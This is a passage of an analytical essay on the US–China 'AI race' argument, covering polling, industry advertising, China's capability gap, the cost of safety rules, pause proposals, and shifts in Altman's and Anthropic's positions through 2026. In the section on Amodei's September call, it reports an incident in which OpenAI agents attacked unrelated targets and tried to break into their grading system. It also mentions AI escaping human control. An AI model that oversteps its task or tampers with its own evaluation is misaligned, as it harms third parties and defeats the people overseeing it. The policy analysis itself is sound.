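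This is a large change for a single prompt, but it may overstate the effect. People who hear a question twice with a warning in between can tell which answer the warning favors, and some will give that answer to oblige. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without the warning. It also included no rebuttal to the warning, such as a reminder that the companies profit from speed, and Robison's results suggest that a rebuttal could erase much of the gain. Even under these favorable conditions, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest option.

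### What advertising can and can't show

Companies and their allies also buy advertising to make the race claim. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models and sells to the military, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post. In it, chief executive Alexandr Wang told Trump, "America must win the AI war." Readers have to supply the premises for that conclusion themselves. By calling the competition a war, Wang cast Trump as a commander and Scale AI as a supplier to the war effort, which are more flattering roles than regulator and regulated company.

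The American Edge Project, an advocacy coalition that Facebook (now Meta) helped to fund from its early days, has aimed at a broader public. It ran advertisements arguing that proposed antitrust laws would weaken American technology companies and help China, and it later made a similar argument about AI. The notes Zuckerberg took to the Senate in 2018 had already included a version of the argument about China. A campaign like this lets a company make the race claim without giving an account in its own name, so nobody can question the speaker.

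Advertisers can count how many people saw a page or a video, but this measures exposure, not persuasion, which is the difference between what those people believe and what they would have believed without the advertisement. The low priority that AP-NORC respondents gave to competing with China doesn't prove that the advertising failed, since the figure might have been even lower without it. High support wouldn't prove that the advertising worked either, because Trump, senators and news reports were making the same claim at the same time, and people who already agreed with it may have paid more attention to the advertisements.

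A national poll may also be the wrong test of Scale AI's advertisement, because Wang needed to reach only one reader and his advisers. An advertisement can give officials language for a policy they already favor, or persuade them that industry will support it, even if it changes nobody's mind about the policy.

### An experiment that would isolate the claim

None of these polls isolates the effect of the race claim, because each compares people's answers to different questions or asks the same people twice. Researchers could isolate it with Hunter and McClelland's method. They would describe a company that has warned of catastrophe and is about to release a powerful model, then randomly vary what its chief executive says. One group would read no account. Others would read that rivals leave the company no choice, that its victory would be better than China's, or that the model will help cure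 diseases. Any reason at all may win some support, so the last version is needed to test whether the race claims win more than a reason unrelated to the race.

The researchers should also vary the harm, from lost jobs to mass death, and replace China with an American competitor in some versions. Some participants would read that the company stands to profit from speed, either with or without the executive's account, which would fill the gap in Robison's design. All participants would then say whether they support a specific law, such as a three-month safety test before release, because people who support "regulation" in general may have very different rules in mind. Separate questions about the premises would show whether the claim changed participants' beliefs about the rival or only reminded them of beliefs they already held.

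Such a study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 55 percent support at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a change as large as the one America's New Majority Project seems to have found, from 19 to 33 percent, would take only about 150 per group. Researchers should ask participants again some weeks later, since a bill usually takes months to reach a vote. They would also need to repeat the study with legislators or their staff, who hear the claim more often than voters do, have a record to defend, and can question the executive.

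## Disputes over whether the race claim is true and sufficient

Such an experiment could show how many people the race claim persuades, but all of them might be mistaken. Some critics say the claim is false because China is not running the race that American companies describe. Others accept the facts but say they don't justify the companies' conduct, because a country can be in a race and still have no good reason to skip a safety test.

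### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, disputes the belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and intends to turn victory into lasting dominance. In *The most dangerous fiction*, he concludes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

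That conclusion is compatible with ordinary competition between Chinese and American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he doubts that China is trying to get there first.

Much of the evidence appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the article and paper are not independent sources. The article traces American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, the year both Lehane and Cruz cited. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic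 problems, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

The Chinese government has also not made a concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Chinese developers have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

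At least one early race claim seems to have had little basis. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to keep up. An official eventually decided that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Defenders of the race claim can reply that official plans are weak evidence, since a government that hoped to surprise its rivals would not publish its plans. The United States might not seem to be racing to AGI either, judging by its officials' statements. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers to create it. In China, too, the ambition is easier to find in companies than in official plans. Transformer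 concedes that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that American technology giants can pay for enormous data centers themselves, while in China the government would have to lead a comparable effort. Government skepticism about superintelligence therefore holds back Chinese companies more than American ones.

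A lack of money and chips may also explain the restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, their strategy could change once they had more of both.

A rival can also reach superintelligence without aiming for it. If the Americans built it, a company that copied each American model to sell a cheaper version would have it some months later. A legislator judging whether China would win if America slowed down therefore needs to know how far behind China is and how much its progress depends on American work.

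### How far behind China is in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates that models whose weights anyone can download, many of the best of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

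For most of 2026, Chinese models seemed to be catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that they trailed US models in performance by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Caixin Global (2026) had already reported a gap of 2.7 percent in April, from Stanford University's AI Index. The last two figures can't both continue the Bloomberg series, since April's is lower than May's, so speakers can find a figure to support either a narrow lead or a wide one.

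A percentage gap is also a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time. Near the top of a test, a difference of a few points may take months to close. Even a gap in months depends on the method used, because developers release models only periodically. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it gives a different answer from comparing it with the nearest one below, and prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and compare those. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

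In November the American lead began to look safer. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had missed its date for a new flagship model. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the American lead as stretching to nine months, up from three to six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper limit. At the start of December 2026, a fair estimate of the lead in released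 models was about half a year, and the lead was probably growing.

The dispute over chips is evidence of competition, because companies uninterested in the frontier would be unlikely to rent so much foreign computing power. But it also shows how much Chinese developers rely on American technology.

Chinese developers also rely on American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A US official said the government believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people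 familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

Washington's explanation is awkward for the race claim. A developer who relies on distillation learns from the leader's answers and so depends on the leader. If distillation explains most of China's progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. The claim that China would overtake a more cautious America is stronger if Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to their own engineering. A witness who tells senators that China copies everything and is also about to take the lead should have to explain how both can be true.

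Overall, the evidence suggests that the contest is close and that Chinese companies have stayed some months behind. It gives little support to the idea that the Chinese state is rushing to build superintelligence.

### What safety rules would cost

Even if China is six months behind and trying hard to catch up, a company that opposes a safety rule on those grounds has to show that the rule would use up a meaningful part of that lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules under discussion would cost only 1 to 2 percent of what American developers spend on training, which would barely reduce the American lead in computing power.

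The essay's calculation starts from a tenfold American lead in total computing power, which it treats as equivalent to being one to two years ahead. It then considers the main safety bills, which are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models can.

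The cost of testing is the easiest of these to estimate. Two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, spend an estimated $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so the essay uses a figure of $25 million. It estimates that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1 percent to the cost of training. People at AI labs told the author that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. The essay adds another 1 percent for measures that campaigners might seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2 percent more, a company with a fixed budget can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

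If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, the same figures convert to the following losses in time.

| Assumption | Added training cost | What remains of a tenfold lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current bills | 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| Current bills, audits and chip tracking | 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
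| The first estimate is ten times too low | 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten rules that each cost 10% | 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The tenfold lead may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) forecasts that the United States will have six to seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, or 12 times as much if it enforces its controls strictly. The forecasts for 2030 range from three to 17 times as much. A smaller lead would leave less room for expensive rules, though a 2 percent cost would reduce a threefold lead only to 2.94.

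The training cost is also a guess. If training cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same testing, with the tenfold allowance for delay and staff, would add 10 percent. A fixed cost would burden smaller developers even more, which is one reason to apply such rules only to the largest companies.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate converts delay into money. Suppose a rule stopped a company from training its next model until regulators had spent three months testing the last one. Even if the test were free, the company would lose three months, nearly half of a seven-month lead. If it could run the test while preparing a release, or train the next model in the meantime, it might keep almost all of that lead. The estimate is therefore convincing for disclosure rules and for tests that run alongside development, but it doesn't cover the approval before release that Altman called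 disastrous.

Some rules also impose burdens that can't be measured in computing power. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Some of them might give up on AI. The essay argues that China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner. If so, rules that discourage ordinary users could do more damage than safety tests at a few large developers.

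Safety rules could also help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which may make espionage harder, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Astral Codex Ten also suggests that modest rules now could prevent a small disaster that would provoke much harsher ones. The essay doesn't measure these benefits, so they show only that safety rules could help America's lead more than they hurt it.

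People who expect the race to have a decisive winner may object to losing even six days. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that AI will eventually take over AI research and speed it up so much that the leader's advantage keeps growing, until the leader can disarm everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who holds this view, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If he is right, a six-month delay might be ruinous, but six days would matter only in a very close finish. If the final margin were equally likely to fall anywhere between a year behind and a year ahead, a six-day delay would change the winner less than 1% of the time.

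Other policies would reduce the American lead far more than safety regulation would. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage from between ten and 30 times to about two times. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed safety regulation because of the race but worked to loosen controls on chips. He argued that America wins when the world, including China, runs on American technology. His positions are consistent if the race is for customers, but then a small reduction in the size of American models because of safety regulation matters even less.

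### Pausing together

"We cannot stop alone" answers calls for one country or company to stop while its rivals continue, but most critics who want a pause want it to bind the rivals too. Astral Codex Ten quotes PauseAI, a campaign group it describes as the most extreme on this question, as "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also sign. A company that justifies racing by pointing to its competitors has no obvious reason to oppose such a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

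Companies can reply that a treaty is useful only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so monitoring large data centers would not be enough.

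A pause might also favor China. According to a footnote in Astral Codex Ten, America is already building advanced AI while China is still learning to make the chips. If a treaty stopped both countries from training models, China could keep improving its chips and be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. A treaty that was fair to America would have to cover chip development, offer compensation, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up.

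These are reasons to think a pause would be hard to negotiate, but they don't show that it is impossible. A company that says it would stop if others did could support work on verification in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten notes that chips that report their location would help inspectors monitor a pause. Rhodium Group says that Anthropic and many supporters of tight technology controls conclude instead that America can risk slowing down only if it slows China at the same time. Chip controls don't require China's agreement, though the smuggling of Nvidia's chips shows that compliance with them is also hard to verify.

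The argument about a pause can distract from more modest bills. A law that makes a company publish its safety policy doesn't stop anyone from building anything, and the case for it doesn't depend on whether China would sign a treaty. The relevant answer to "What about China?" for such a bill is the estimate of its cost.

### Whether racing helps the country that races

Racing might be the wrong choice even if China would win whenever the United States slowed down. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence, the United States risks losing, provoking a war, and losing control of the technology.

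At most one side can win, and it may not be America. A race could also make war more likely. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Because neither side could measure the other's AI reliably, both might expect to win. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues concede that such an attack may be unlikely, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power.

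They consider the third danger potentially far worse. Building advanced AI without regard for safety is easier and faster than building it safely, so a race rewards whoever takes less care. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If such a system escaped human control, it would matter little which country had built it.

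Aschenbrenner sees the same danger as a reason to race. He argues that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety and then set terms for everyone else, much as Amodei told ChinaTalk. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China stood by while America built superintelligence, and then either accepted American terms or could be overthrown with bearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator take power in the United States.

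Some of the race's promoters have described its danger. Alexandr Wang, who had bought the newspaper advertisement telling Trump to win the "AI war", and Eric Schmidt, who founded SCSP, wrote a 2025 strategy paper with Dan Hendrycks. Rendall and colleagues quote its warning that officials afraid of losing the race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, a gamble the paper compares to "global Russian roulette".

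The disagreement is largely about whether people can control superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with what they call the extinction doctrine. Under both, AI soon becomes overwhelmingly powerful, but under the first its builders stay in charge, and under the second they probably don't. Suppose racing raises America's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than five points. Nobody has measured either change, and Rendall and colleagues don't try to. They show that racing could leave the racer worse off, which is enough to put the burden of argument on a company that assumes winning would make people safe.

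### Refused accounts, true and false

Scott and Lyman's two grounds for refusing an account help to show what kind of reply each objection calls for.

| Objection | Ground for refusing the account | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| China is not racing to superintelligence | Unreasonable, to an audience that shares this view of China | Evidence of what Chinese developers want and how fast they would move alone |
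| The rule would cost only a few days | Unreasonable, because the account exaggerates the rule's effect | An estimate of the delay that this particular rule would cause |
| Both countries could pause | Unreasonable as an excuse, because the speaker has another choice | Evidence that China would refuse a treaty or could cheat on it |
| Racing risks everyone's lives | Illegitimate, because the act is too grave | Strong evidence that the company can control what it builds |

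The last objection can also be a charge that the account is unreasonable. A company that says racing will protect the country is making a factual claim, and the danger of war or lost control may contradict it. Critics should say which complaint they mean, because otherwise the company may answer the moral one with figures on Chinese models.

Even if every factual objection to the race claim is correct, an audience may still honor it, because listeners judge it against what they take to be common knowledge. Senators take for granted that China is racing, so a witness who repeats the claim sounds sensible, while one who cites the AI+ Initiative to dispute it has to explain why. A true statement about the American lead may likewise sound wrong to the many Americans who think China is ahead.

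Few listeners have a reason to do the work of checking the claim. A senator would have to choose among conflicting measures of the gap, estimate a delay that the witness has not estimated, and judge a foreign government's intentions. Accepting the claim is also politically safer, since a senator who does so wrongly can say that nearly everyone else did too, whereas wrongly dismissing it may bring blame for losing the race.

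## What happens when a company changes its account

A senator who can't verify a race claim can still compare it with what the same executive said before. In two years Sam Altman went from asking the Senate to require licenses for AI to warning it against requiring approval before release. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unilaterally, called for everyone to slow down together, and then delayed a model on its own.

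By Scott and Lyman's reasoning, an executive who testifies first as a worried scientist and later as a patriotic competitor may have to account for the change, and listeners may wonder whether the worry was real. But listeners don't always question the change, and Scott and Lyman add that one with a stake in accepting the new account may help the speaker by playing down the earlier commitment or reinterpreting it.

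When a company changes its account, the audience may conclude either that new evidence changed the speaker's mind or that the speaker is saying what suits the moment. A speaker who has learned something should be able to name the new evidence, which should have emerged between the two statements and bear on the point that changed. A speaker who says what suits the moment will tend to drift toward what the current audience wants to hear. If the new account costs the speaker money or annoys the people in the room, that is some evidence of a real change of mind, though not proof. People can also sincerely hold opinions that benefit them financially.

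### Altman in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He thought the United States should regulate first and then bring in other countries, and he mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

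In May 2025, when Ted Cruz asked Altman about government approval before release, Altman called it disastrous. The licensing he had once proposed was not identical, because a license can cover a developer without requiring officials to approve each model, and Cruz had described a heavy-handed version of approval. Still, a license that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not mention his earlier proposal. He had also changed his view of how America should lead, from writing rules in 2023 to keeping them light in 2025.

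His stated reason, that he had "learned more about how the world works", is close to mystification because it implies good reasons without giving them. He played down DeepSeek's R1, the most obvious new evidence for a race claim, and did not say that AI had turned out to be safer than he had feared.

Experience with European regulators may not explain the shift. Altman complained in 2025 that their rules could leave users months behind, but he was already complaining about them in 2023. Barely a week after asking the Senate to require licenses, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, and then withdrew the threat. He may always have distinguished good rules from bad ones, or he may have been telling American senators one thing and Europeans another.

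Between the 2023 and 2025 hearings, Altman's audience changed more visibly than the evidence did. The 2023 subcommittee wanted oversight, the 2025 committee wanted to win the AI race, and both times Altman gave the answer the chair was most ready to accept. This suggests that he changed his position to suit his audience, though two hearings can't settle the matter. His earlier position wasn't necessarily the honest one, either. Critics in 2023 suspected that licenses would protect OpenAI from newcomers, so both positions could have served the company.

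Cruz had good reason not to press him, because a former supporter of licensing who now called prior approval disastrous was a useful witness. Scott and Lyman describe an accommodating listener who behaves much the same way.

By September 2026 Altman had changed his position again, toward slowing AI development through collective action. This time a checkable event, the break-in at Hugging Face, had happened between the old position and the new one.

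### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's changes are easier to trace, because the company published its reasons as it went. Since 2023 it had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older versions defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place.

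Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put it more bluntly, telling TIME (as quoted by PC Gamer) that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

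This is the "we cannot stop alone" account, strengthened by the claim that stopping alone could do harm. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it was changing its promise because of what competitors might do.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. The thresholds in the old policy had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial took so much time that more powerful models were available before it ended. The government had also come to put competitiveness first. And one company might be unable to achieve some protections planned for later models alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute,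 calls its own highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic tried the policy for two and a half years, and a sympathetic reader can conclude that it learned where the policy failed. A suspicious reader can point out that the company dropped the promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic answers part of this charge by saying that it could have defined the upper levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for candor, arguing that officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. He also concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

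Being candid about a change makes a company more believable, but it doesn't give others more reason to rely on the company. A legislator who saw the old promise as a reason to wait before passing a law lost that reason in February, no matter how honestly the company explained the change.

Anthropic did retain some commitments that depend on its competitors. It commits to following its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July update, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of these commitments. By contrast, OpenAI's clause on competitors lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless.

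### From disclosure to binding rules

On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They report that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They also report that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They warn of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development.

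Under the conditions Favaro and Clark set for a pause, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause along with the others if compliance could be verified. Favaro and Clark write that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation they want.

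In February, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company might leave the world less safe. In June, it said that such a pause was possible but would achieve little. The two statements are compatible, but the second is easier to test because Anthropic concedes in it that a company could choose to stop.

Anthropic asked for the means to make an industrywide pause possible. Fortune (2026) overstated this request, reporting that the company was urging a pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware remarked that the company was talking about a pause while teaching its AI to build itself. In a response, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the plan as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control", in a passage on why the race can't slow down. Anthropic had cited competition in February to explain why it could not promise to pause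 alone, and others were now citing competition as an argument against a joint pause.

Dario Amodei changed his position on legislation the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported laws that required companies only to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He writes that the risks are now clearly here, and he wants the government to treat the most powerful models as it treats airplanes, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This is close to the approval process that Altman called disastrous a year earlier.

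Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence. It had shown that AI posed real risks to cybersecurity, which to him proved that such models had become strategically important. He also says it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense, and that measures such as disclosure laws and export controls "have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's earlier position therefore depended partly on what its audience would accept. Adapting a position in this way is milder than saying something one doesn't believe, but a senator could ask whether the new request also stops short of what Amodei thinks necessary.

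He kept the race claim. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and that democracies should deny their adversaries advanced chips. In early 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that the argument about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct". He still thought China's victory would be a disaster, but no longer thought that danger ruled out binding rules at home.

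### The September call

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Puel (2026) presented the essay to French readers in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* and asked whether Amodei was changing doctrine.

Amodei says two developments convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

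He also explains why he had not said this earlier. He thinks campaigners' first calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models do show what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, he was right both to oppose a pause in 2023 and to want a slower pace now.

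This is a much better account of a change than Altman gave in 2025. Amodei cites events that happened after the earlier statements and are relevant to how much danger haste creates. The incident involved a model from OpenAI, a competitor, but he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His account is weaker on timing, because Favaro and Clark had already described most of the acceleration in June.

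Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The first is the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If so, Anthropic would lose little by it, and the call for one is by itself little evidence of how much the company would give up.

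### Who believed it

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably. If the leading American developers all want a common limit, none can easily tell Congress that its American rivals force it to race.

In Washington, Trump and many members of Congress doubted the danger, the executives' motives, or both. Some commentators used the race claim against the company. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump for a series of social media posts that week about winning. Amodei had tried to answer the objection that a slowdown would help China by asking for chip controls as well, but people who already accepted that America must never slow down had no reason to consider the rest of his plan.

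Others accepted Amodei as someone who makes AI but rejected the role he had taken in advising the country about it. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called him probably the most annoying chief executive in the country. Its headline ended "Shut Up And Dribble", a taunt for athletes who talk about politics.

Karpf, a critic of the industry, refused Amodei the same role for nearly the opposite reason. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to list its shares, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he asked why anyone should let the AI industry police itself. In Scott and Lyman's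 terms, he found the account illegitimate, whether or not it was sincere.

It isn't clear whether the share listing gave Anthropic a selfish reason to support a slowdown. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. But investors paying for rapid growth would not normally welcome a promise to grow more carefully. An accusation of selfish motives may do damage either way, as such accusations did in Robison's experiments.

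Amodei had addressed suspicions of this kind before. In June he rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem. He wrote that people worry because the risks are real, and that he considers it his duty to be open about them. In September he said that Anthropic had been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules for its own benefit) because it supported regulation. These replies show that he expected the charge, but they can't refute it, since a company using warnings to raise its value would say the same.

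Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objected to the parts of Amodei's account that had not changed. He agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He also thought Amodei's essay was contradictory to say that AI may become powerful enough to escape human control while assuming that the United States would control it after winning.

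Amodei's proposals did find some support. By late November he could point to a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and to a new hotline with China for reporting incidents. Anthropic's lobbying changed more slowly than his essays. A draft bill it had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, did not include the proposals on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a bill as a template as late as September.

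### A delay of six weeks

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He still called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. No incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its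 developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

In its report on February's change of policy, Semafor described the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as suggesting that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. Anthropic has since slowed development without that help, so the claim is now false if taken literally. It could still be true that a company can slow down only a little by itself, or that doing so has little effect.

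Amodei proposes that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will meanwhile try a wait of 14 days. If Amodei considers 60 to 90 days appropriate, Anthropic is prepared to wait about a sixth to a quarter of that time without a law, and it thinks competition prevents roughly the rest.

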